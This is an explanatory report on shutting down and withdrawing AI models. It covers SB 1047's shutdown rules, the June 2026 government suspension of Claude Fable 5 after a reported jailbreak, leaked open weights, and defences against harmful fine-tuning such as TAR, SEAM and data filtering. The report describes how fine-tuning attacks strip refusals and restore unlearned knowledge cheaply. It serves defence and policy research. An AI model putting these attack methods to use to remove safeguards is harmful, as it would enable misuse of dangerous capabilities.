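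Deletion is much more drastic than a shutdown because a company that has deleted its weights cannot restore the service or run the model again to find out what went wrong. A deletion order would also bind only the company in court. If it had already published the weights, every downloaded copy would still work after the company deleted its own.

### Finding every copy

To stop a model, a developer must first know where it is running. The table compares how the two definitions apply to the main kinds of copy.

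| Copy | April 2024 definition | August 2024 definition | What stops it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | Covered | Covered | The developer stops answering requests |
| On rented cloud machines | Covered expressly | Covered if the developer controls it | The developer or the cloud company ends the deployment |
| A customer's fine-tuned version on the host's servers | Covered as a derivative | Covered if the developer controls it | The host disables each version |
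| A backup | Must not run | Must not run, if the developer controls it | The developer restricts who can load it |
| A stranger's download | Probably not covered | Not covered | Nothing the developer can do alone |

A developer can easily shut down a model on its own servers, because every request passes through software the developer runs. Shutting it down on cloud platforms requires separate arrangements with cloud partners, since several of them may sell the model at once.

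Fine-tuned versions are easy to overlook. Some hosts store a customer's fine-tuning as a small add-on that works only with the original model, so disabling the original also disables the add-on. If the host has instead made a complete copy for each customer, turning off the original leaves those copies running, so the host needs a reliable list of them.

Backups don't need to be destroyed, but someone has to make sure that an automatic recovery system doesn't treat the shutdown as a fault and restart the model. Customers' software can cause a similar problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to look for indirect routes to a suspended model, such as alternative names, automatic fallback rules and secondary platforms that pass requests along.

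Both versions of the bill required the developer's written protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. Setting those conditions in advance matters because a shutdown costs the company money and angers its customers, which gives executives strong reasons to wait for more evidence during an incident. A usable rule might require the head of security to suspend the model if outside testers confirm a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and engineers can't block it within 24 hours. The 24 hours would give engineers time to try smaller fixes first.

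### The order of 12 June 2026

A real shutdown came three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreign person inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cited a Bloomberg report on the letter.

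The order left Americans free to use the models. But export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The restriction therefore applied to a Canadian living in Texas and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

It took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. An account holder's email address and payment card don't establish citizenship. Business customers are even harder to check, because one company's software may pass along requests from thousands of employees, or from automated agents working for them. The only quick way to exclude every foreigner was to disable both models for all customers, so Anthropic did that. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

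*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the cut-off at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived. By then Anthropic had read the order, chosen how to comply and announced the result. A developer can therefore switch off a hosted model within hours, even one deployed, by Anthropic's account, to hundreds of millions of people.

Conditions for the shutdown were favourable, though, because the company was willing to comply and nobody had reported a theft of the weights. The shutdown also could not undo anything people had done with Fable 5 in its first three days. Anyone who had used it to write an exploit, or saved its answers to train another model, still had the results.

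The suspension was also not a full shutdown as the April 2024 bill defined one. Anthropic kept working on the model's safeguards during this time, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. Taken literally, the bill's requirement of "cessation of operation" on every machine in the developer's custody would have ruled out running the model for such tests. A shutdown order that allows controlled testing would make it much easier to check a repair before restoring the model.

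### Did a narrow jailbreak justify a recall?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws. It disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of such a widely used model, and said that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

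That last argument is strong because attackers have so far found ways past every developer's safeguards. If any jailbreak triggered a recall, no advanced model would remain on the market. But the argument doesn't settle how serious this jailbreak was, which outsiders continued to dispute after Anthropic compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models.

The administration also had reasons that did not depend on how narrow the jailbreak was. An official told Axios that the government had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If Fable 5 gave attackers a new advantage, a delay could have helped defenders prepare.

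But an order aimed at foreigners was poorly suited to that purpose. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, who could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The cut-off also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and fix flaws in critical software. American allies lost it too, which weakened their ability to defend themselves, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

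Reactions to the order were mostly hostile. Kahn quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called it "simply cartoonish" and pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

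A short suspension should need less evidence than a permanent recall, because it can be reversed. When a credible report of a jailbreak arrives, nobody can be sure on the first day how much else the technique unlocks. A pause of a few days to find out would be defensible even if it turned out to unlock very little. This order, however, had no end date and gave the company little to respond to. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". In June 2026 no such process existed, and the government and the company had not agreed how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify switching off a model.

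### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

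The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in stages, starting with its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

Anthropic had by then trained a classifier to block the technique that Amazon reported. It also promised to:

- give government evaluators earlier access to major new models and their safeguards
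- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It is hard to tell which of these the government had insisted on. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Anthropic also said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and would monitor reports around the clock. These commitments form part of a decision rule, but they don't specify when Anthropic would take a model offline.

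*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, argued that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The new classifier and the promises may explain the reversal just as well. Still, Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists Moonshot among the developers whose models customers can run on their own machines. An order to the developer can't switch off those copies.

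### When a developer withdraws published weights

Microsoft had shown this on a small scale in April 2024, when one of its research teams published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took the weights down within about a day. The team said on the social network X that it had forgotten to run toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output that Microsoft required before release.

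Microsoft had withdrawn its own copy of WizardLM-2, but by then other people had downloaded the files. The model remained easy to get because they posted copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, where the team had also posted it, and companies that rent out open models soon offered it too.

A day was plenty of time to download the model. The largest version had about 141 billion weights, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. A home connection running at 100 megabits per second can download that in a little over six hours, and one person with a complete copy can supply everyone else.

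Microsoft also had little legal power over the copies, because it had released the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits users to copy and share it. Meta had a better claim when somebody leaked its first LLaMA model in March 2023, because it had licensed the model only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the model kept circulating on file-sharing networks. Neither company's model was known to have a hazardous capability, so hosting sites had less reason to search for copies than they would have for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

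### What hosting sites and cloud companies can still do

A willing hosting site can remove the original page and any identical copies, which it can find automatically by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. Altered versions are harder to catch because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. People often alter models for innocent reasons, such as compressing them to run on cheaper machines, and a site would have to look for those versions by name, description or behaviour.

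Removal still has some value. Many people use whatever is easiest to find, and software that automatically fetches a model from its usual address will stop working. If the developer releases a corrected version at the same time, most ordinary users will probably switch to it. Removal has the least effect on people who wanted the dangerous version and are prepared to search for it.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because a downloaded model is useless without a machine that can run it. Cloud companies can stop offering a withdrawn model as a ready-made service and close the accounts of customers they catch misusing a private copy. But they can't easily see which model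 a customer is running on a rented machine, and they have no control over people who own their hardware or rent it from a less careful company abroad.

SB 1047 would have used this chokepoint only at a very large scale. The August text required operators of computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of the time. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model "covered".

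Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory for the largest WizardLM-2, so a customer who rented such a server to run a withdrawn model would have been well below the bill's threshold. Bigger models need more machines, so cloud companies have more influence over the most capable open models than over those that fit on a desktop computer.

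## Can published weights be trained to resist harmful fine-tuning?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies, so the only protection left is what it built into the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make that protection harder to remove. Several slow an attacker down, but none has yet withstood a full range of attacks in independent tests without making the model less capable.

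### Undoing refusals and adding knowledge

Harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals or teach it something it doesn't know. Undoing refusals takes little training because the model already has the knowledge. A large model learns a good deal about disease, chemistry and computer security during its original training. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes whether the model answers, not what it knows. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that in 2023, researchers undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20.

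Adding missing knowledge to a model is harder than removing its refusals, because the attacker has to find accurate material on the subject, which may be scarce for weapons, and then train the model for long enough to learn it.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured something close to this difference. They fine-tuned several models until each scored above 60 percent on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. An ordinary Llama model from Meta took 10 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. A model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology, took about 126 steps at the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The two models had different origins, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Even 126 steps is very little training compared with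 training a model from scratch.

### Tamper-resistant training

The best-known attempt to make safeguards survive fine-tuning came out in August 2024, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the law in mind. They argued that a developer might breach its duty of reasonable care if malicious people could easily customise its model to cause critical harm. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

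λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. The average covers attacks drawn at random from a set that the developer has prepared.
- D_TR is text on the dangerous subject. L_TR is a penalty that is low if the attacked model still handles that text badly.
- D_retain is ordinary text. L_retain is a penalty that rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text, or if its internal activations on that text drift away from those of the starting model.
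- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each penalty counts.

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be tamper-resistant, and then runs hundreds of rounds of training. One round goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. It measures L_TR on the attacked copy, to see how much the attack achieved.
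3. It works out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. An exact answer would require tracing the effect of each weight through all 64 steps, which is very expensive. TAR takes a shortcut by calculating the best change for the attacked copy and applying it to the original.
4. It repeats this for several simulated attacks, averages the results, and adds the change that best preserves ordinary ability. The two λs set the balance.
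5. It applies the combined change to the original weights and throws the attacked copies away. This completes one turn of the outer loop.

For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with λ_TR at 4 and λ_retain at 1, weighting the tampering penalty four times as heavily as the retain penalty.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model for keeping the simulated attacker's error high, it learned to make the error rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its guesses about the next word evenly. With enough rounds, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

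They tested the result on Llama-3-8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons work but don't ask about weapons directly. Random guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares the biology results with those of two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU.

| Defence | Biology score before attack | Biology score after attack, average of 26 attacks | General knowledge before attack |
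|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded about 64 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR's resistance varied when an attack differed from the ones they had simulated, and later tests showed the same weakness.

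### Self-destructing models

Wang and colleagues developed a different method, called SEAM, which allows harmful fine-tuning but makes it ruin the rest of the model as it proceeds.

The method depends on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η (eta) to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on ordinary examples changes by roughly

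−η × |g_a| × |g_b| × cos(g_a, g_b)

Here |g| is the length of a gradient, and the cosine measures how closely the two gradients agree in direction, from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). SEAM trains the model until the cosine is negative, which makes the whole expression positive. Every step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

The full training objective is

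L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

L_sd is the cosine. L_ul increases the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also preserved its ordinary ability. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Calculating exactly how L_sd changes with every weight would be far too slow for a large model, so they estimate it by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients shift.

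None of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried produced a model that was both harmful and useful. On Llama-2-7B, weak attacks left the model about as harmless as before. The strongest attack cut its average score on general tests from about 51 percent to below 30 percent, close to guessing on some of them, and its answers to harmful questions stopped being informative.

However, an attacker who ruins a copy loses only one training run and can start again from the original download, trying different settings until something works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might design an attack that trains for a specific harm while protecting the model's general ability. They also lacked the computing power to test SEAM on very large models.

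### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject and normally on everything else. RMU and a similar method, RepNoise, do this by pushing the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards random noise, so that its later layers receive little usable information. TAR's weapons version begins with this kind of safeguard.

Despite its name, unlearning often keeps a model from using knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a Llama model treated with an unlearning method called ELM scored 20 percent, slightly worse than guessing, but passed 60 percent after 20 steps of fine-tuning. To reach that level, the untreated model took 10 steps at the same learning rate, a TAR model took about 66, and the model trained without the filtered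 material took about 126. If ELM had removed the knowledge, we would expect its model to have needed much closer to 126 steps.

The comparison is imperfect because the untreated Llama scored only 48 percent before fine-tuning, so any model that reached 60 percent had also learned something new or become better at the test. Still, 20 steps seem unlikely to teach a subject from nothing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, concluded more generally that current defences raise baseline safety but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

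### The first claims of durability

The early defences seemed to work well in their developers' own tests. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper at first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the tests of RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the same model, code and data and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original tests had kept fixed. Trying a few random orders was enough to find attacks that succeeded. TAR also failed when they varied the order. Other small changes had similar effects, such as running the same fine-tuning with different software or rewording the template around the test questions.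 The revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

Qi and colleagues also found that "unlearned" information was often easy to recover, and that a model's WMDP score was sometimes a poor indicator of whether it had forgotten the knowledge. They allowed that some defences might still make attacks harder, but recommended narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time in this way could be more useful than the word "durable" to a court deciding whether a safeguard was reasonable.

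Luck still affects results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports three runs of one attack on RepNoise that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data. The model's harmfulness scores after the three runs were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. A newer defence called BECON scored between 24.6 and 27.5 in the same test, so RepNoise would have looked like the better defence if only the run that scored 15.7 had been done.

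### TamperBench

Until 2026, research groups mostly chose their own attacks and measures of success. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on new defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result confirmed by outside testers was several hundred. In February 2026 they released TamperBench to put models and defences through the same tests.

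They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had already added defences, including TAR. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1. A high score requires the model to comply and to give a specific, convincing answer. They measured ordinary ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten answer choices per question.

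For nearly every pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, they tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted a result only if the model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some tampered models looked dangerous but had become useless. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59 percent to 18 percent when they optimised an attack for harmfulness alone.

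The nine kinds of tampering included two that represent accidents, in which someone fine-tunes a model on harmless text.

| Kind of tampering | Harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights | 0.82 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning of a small add-on, known as LoRA | 0.81 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning in another language | 0.76 on average |
| Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak (three variants) | 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 on average |
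| Interference with internal activations, leaving the weights unchanged | Comparatively mild for the larger models |
| Harmless fine-tuning, of all the weights or of an add-on | Higher than before, with little loss of ability |

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the smallest models scored lower, but mainly because their harmful answers were vague and unconvincing. Greater size did not help in preliminary tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 under one attack and the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.83 under the same attack.

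TAR held up best among the five ready-made defended models, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's (lower is better). After malicious tampering, it refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. A defence called CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

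Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left scores within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models' ordinary ability and still left them with harmfulness averages of at least 0.70.

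Some defences did better against a weaker attacker. The team limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful, then tuned two of the defences to resist it. Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither defence got any model below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. A defence like this could be useful against careless users or a small amount of harmful material in training data, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

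All the defences in the study were meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. TamperBench can also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but the study did not focus on those, so its results provide little evidence about them.

### Training for longer

An attacker can also fine-tune the model for longer than the defence's inventors did in their tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen defences and found that each relied on narrow assumptions about what the attacker would do. Some protected the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack like TAR's. The developer has to choose these assumptions before release, while the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the published weights.

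They tested six of the defences, excluding TAR and SEAM, in 72 runs across four models and three learning rates. Each attack made three passes through its harmful examples. All 72 models were more harmful afterwards than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

The defences generally failed, but one called VAA kept one model's harmfulness low throughout the attack. Some other models became harmful only by losing general ability, which makes them less useful to an attacker. VAA didn't keep harmfulness low on every model, so a developer couldn't assume that it would protect a new one.

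If short simulated attacks are the problem, a developer could simulate longer ones. TAR runs a fresh attack in every round, so longer attacks quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change δ (delta) it made to the weights, and reuses that change for many rounds of defence. In each of those rounds, PATCHER minimises

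α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the model's error at giving safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked weights θ + δ count compared with the unattacked weights θ.

On a small model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER cut the success rate of harmful requests after one attack from 56 to 18 percent. With a different set of harmful training examples, it cut the rate on the same test only from 76 to 71 percent. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these experiments, with harmful requests succeeding 72 to 97 percent of the time. PATCHER is an improvement, but its protection depends heavily on which data the attacker uses.

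### What the defences cost honest users

TAR substantially reduces a model's general capabilities. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons subjects. Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss on the harder MMLU-Pro, where the TAR model scored 18 percent and the undefended model about 45 percent. Part of that drop occurred because the TAR model often failed to give the letter of its answer, but allowing for this raised its score only to 24 percent. A developer would struggle to persuade people to use such a model when an undefended one of the same size was available.

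T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered the Llama models' scores to 7 to 9 percent, no better than guessing. CTRL's method may not be the cause, since training on the same kinds of data without it did similar damage. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after fine-tuning the model for particular tasks, so its tests could have missed a loss of general ability before that fine-tuning.

Legitimate fine-tuning matters too, because the freedom to adapt a model is a main reason for publishing its weights. After fine-tuning for harmless tasks, the SEAM model scored 89.7 percent at sorting news articles, compared with 90 percent for the original, and 17.3 percent on school mathematics, compared with 18.8 percent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, it did not self-destruct, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16 percent to 8 percent.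 Professional work on dangerous subjects, such as vaccine research, would be a harder test because its training data may closely resemble an attacker's.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, has since helped to prove a limit on a broad class of these defences. The proof starts from a standard result about training. Under simplifying assumptions, the best possible method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within an error ε (epsilon) of its goal after a number of steps equal to about

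√(2 × L × d² / ε)

where d is the distance between the starting weights and the goal, and L measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change. A larger L forces the trainer to take smaller steps, much as a driver has to slow down on a road with tight bends. If L rises by a factor of 10,000, the number of steps rises by a factor of about 100.

A defender can try to slow an attacker down by increasing d or L. Increasing d is difficult because a well-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues therefore built SpecDef, a defence that makes L enormous without changing the model's outputs. Applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. At high enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning broke the protected language models at every learning rate tested. But SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, so honest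 users could no longer adapt the model.

It also fails against an attacker who understands the defence. Suppose the defender has inflated the numbers that control L to a size of M. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can reduce M to its r-th root by making the model about r times larger. If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces M to 100, and quadrupling it reduces M to 10. If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double r to reduce it to the same value as before, so the model size the attacker needs grows much more slowly than M.

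The theorem covers only defences that work by slowing training down, and it may apply only in part to self-destructing models, which are also designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages them. It also leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, whom no safeguard in somebody else's weights could stop. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a secure defence would have to rely on something other than slowing training. One candidate is the absence of dangerous knowledge, because an attacker who has restored normal training speed still has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

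## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training work better?

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training has worked better so far, at least for biology. An attacker can't bring back knowledge that a model never had. Developers keep the knowledge out by data filtering, which means removing texts on a dangerous subject before training begins. In the best-known experiment, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as models with other defences. But the computing needed to undo a filter still costs little, and a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt.

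### How the filter works

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They wanted models that lacked the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. For safety they worked with a proxy, biology that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their full filter had four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the proxy topics and listed their key terms.
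2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 91 percent of the total.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, which included ordinary biology.
4. The program dropped the documents that scored above a set threshold and returned the rest to the training data.

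The word search takes very little computing, and it leaves less than a tenth of the documents for the classifier to process. Running the classifier took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

The filter removes a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98 percent of the unwanted documents, only 44 percent of what it flags is unwanted. The researchers accepted this because they considered missing an unwanted document worse than removing a harmless one.

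### The models and the tests

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the word search flagged, between 8 and 9 percent of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" model's data differed from this only in the last 50 billion tokens, where the classifier cleared some of the flagged documents and the team removed about 5 percent.

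For comparison, the team tried circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training. It scrambles the model's internal activations when the model reads dangerous text.

The tests used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice set that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. A model can score well above chance on these without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent and random guessing only 25. The team made two stricter versions. In one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In the other, which had 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the choices together and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

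On the first version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered the score further. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The team found no overall loss on 53 non-biology subjects or on tests of everyday reasoning and reading, whereas TAR lowered its models' general knowledge scores by about ten percentage points. But the filter removes much of the literature that a virologist would ask about, and these tests would not measure that loss.

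### How much fine-tuning it withstood

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas attackers in earlier studies had consistently undone other defences within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

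The figure of 10,000 steps applies only to that attack. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model from the same project lasted only about 126 steps. That was about six times as long as an unlearned model and twice as long as a TAR model, still an advantage but a smaller one. Step counts from different experiments are hard to compare, because a model learns more per step when the learning rate is higher or the text is more suitable.

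*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much. Four attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable training text and the skill to use it.

The protection depends mainly on how hard the dangerous text is to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The latter figure is an informed guess, because nobody has measured how much genuinely dangerous text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

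Leaving data out of training is little obstacle when that data is public. Maiwald and McNeill's team left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are in the public domain, then restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing.

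The main experiment had other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They trained models of only one size, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the results were weaker than other open models of that size. Multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge can't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A better attack might also have succeeded where theirs failed.

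### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering controls the information a model is trained on, but people can still supply documents in a prompt. To test this, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, even though the abstract contained the answer.

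The two defences therefore complement each other. A filtered model lacks the knowledge, and circuit breaking stops it from using knowledge that someone else supplies. Models with both also did better against prompts containing worked examples and against interference with their activations.

However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. The likely reason is that fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, as it removes other defences added after training, and leaves a filtered model that can still use the information in the abstracts. A second defence therefore helps only if the attacker can't remove it first, because the attacker doesn't need to teach the filtered model the subject.

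The team also tried a third defence, teaching the model false facts about the dangerous topics. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

It is debatable how much the weakness in the prompt test matters. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for the questions in the experiment, which a non-expert could easily answer from one abstract. It would be less convincing for a model that could combine dozens of papers and correct a beginner's mistakes. That danger is plausible, but the experiment did not test for it.

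### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents is crude because an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and models can learn from such fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

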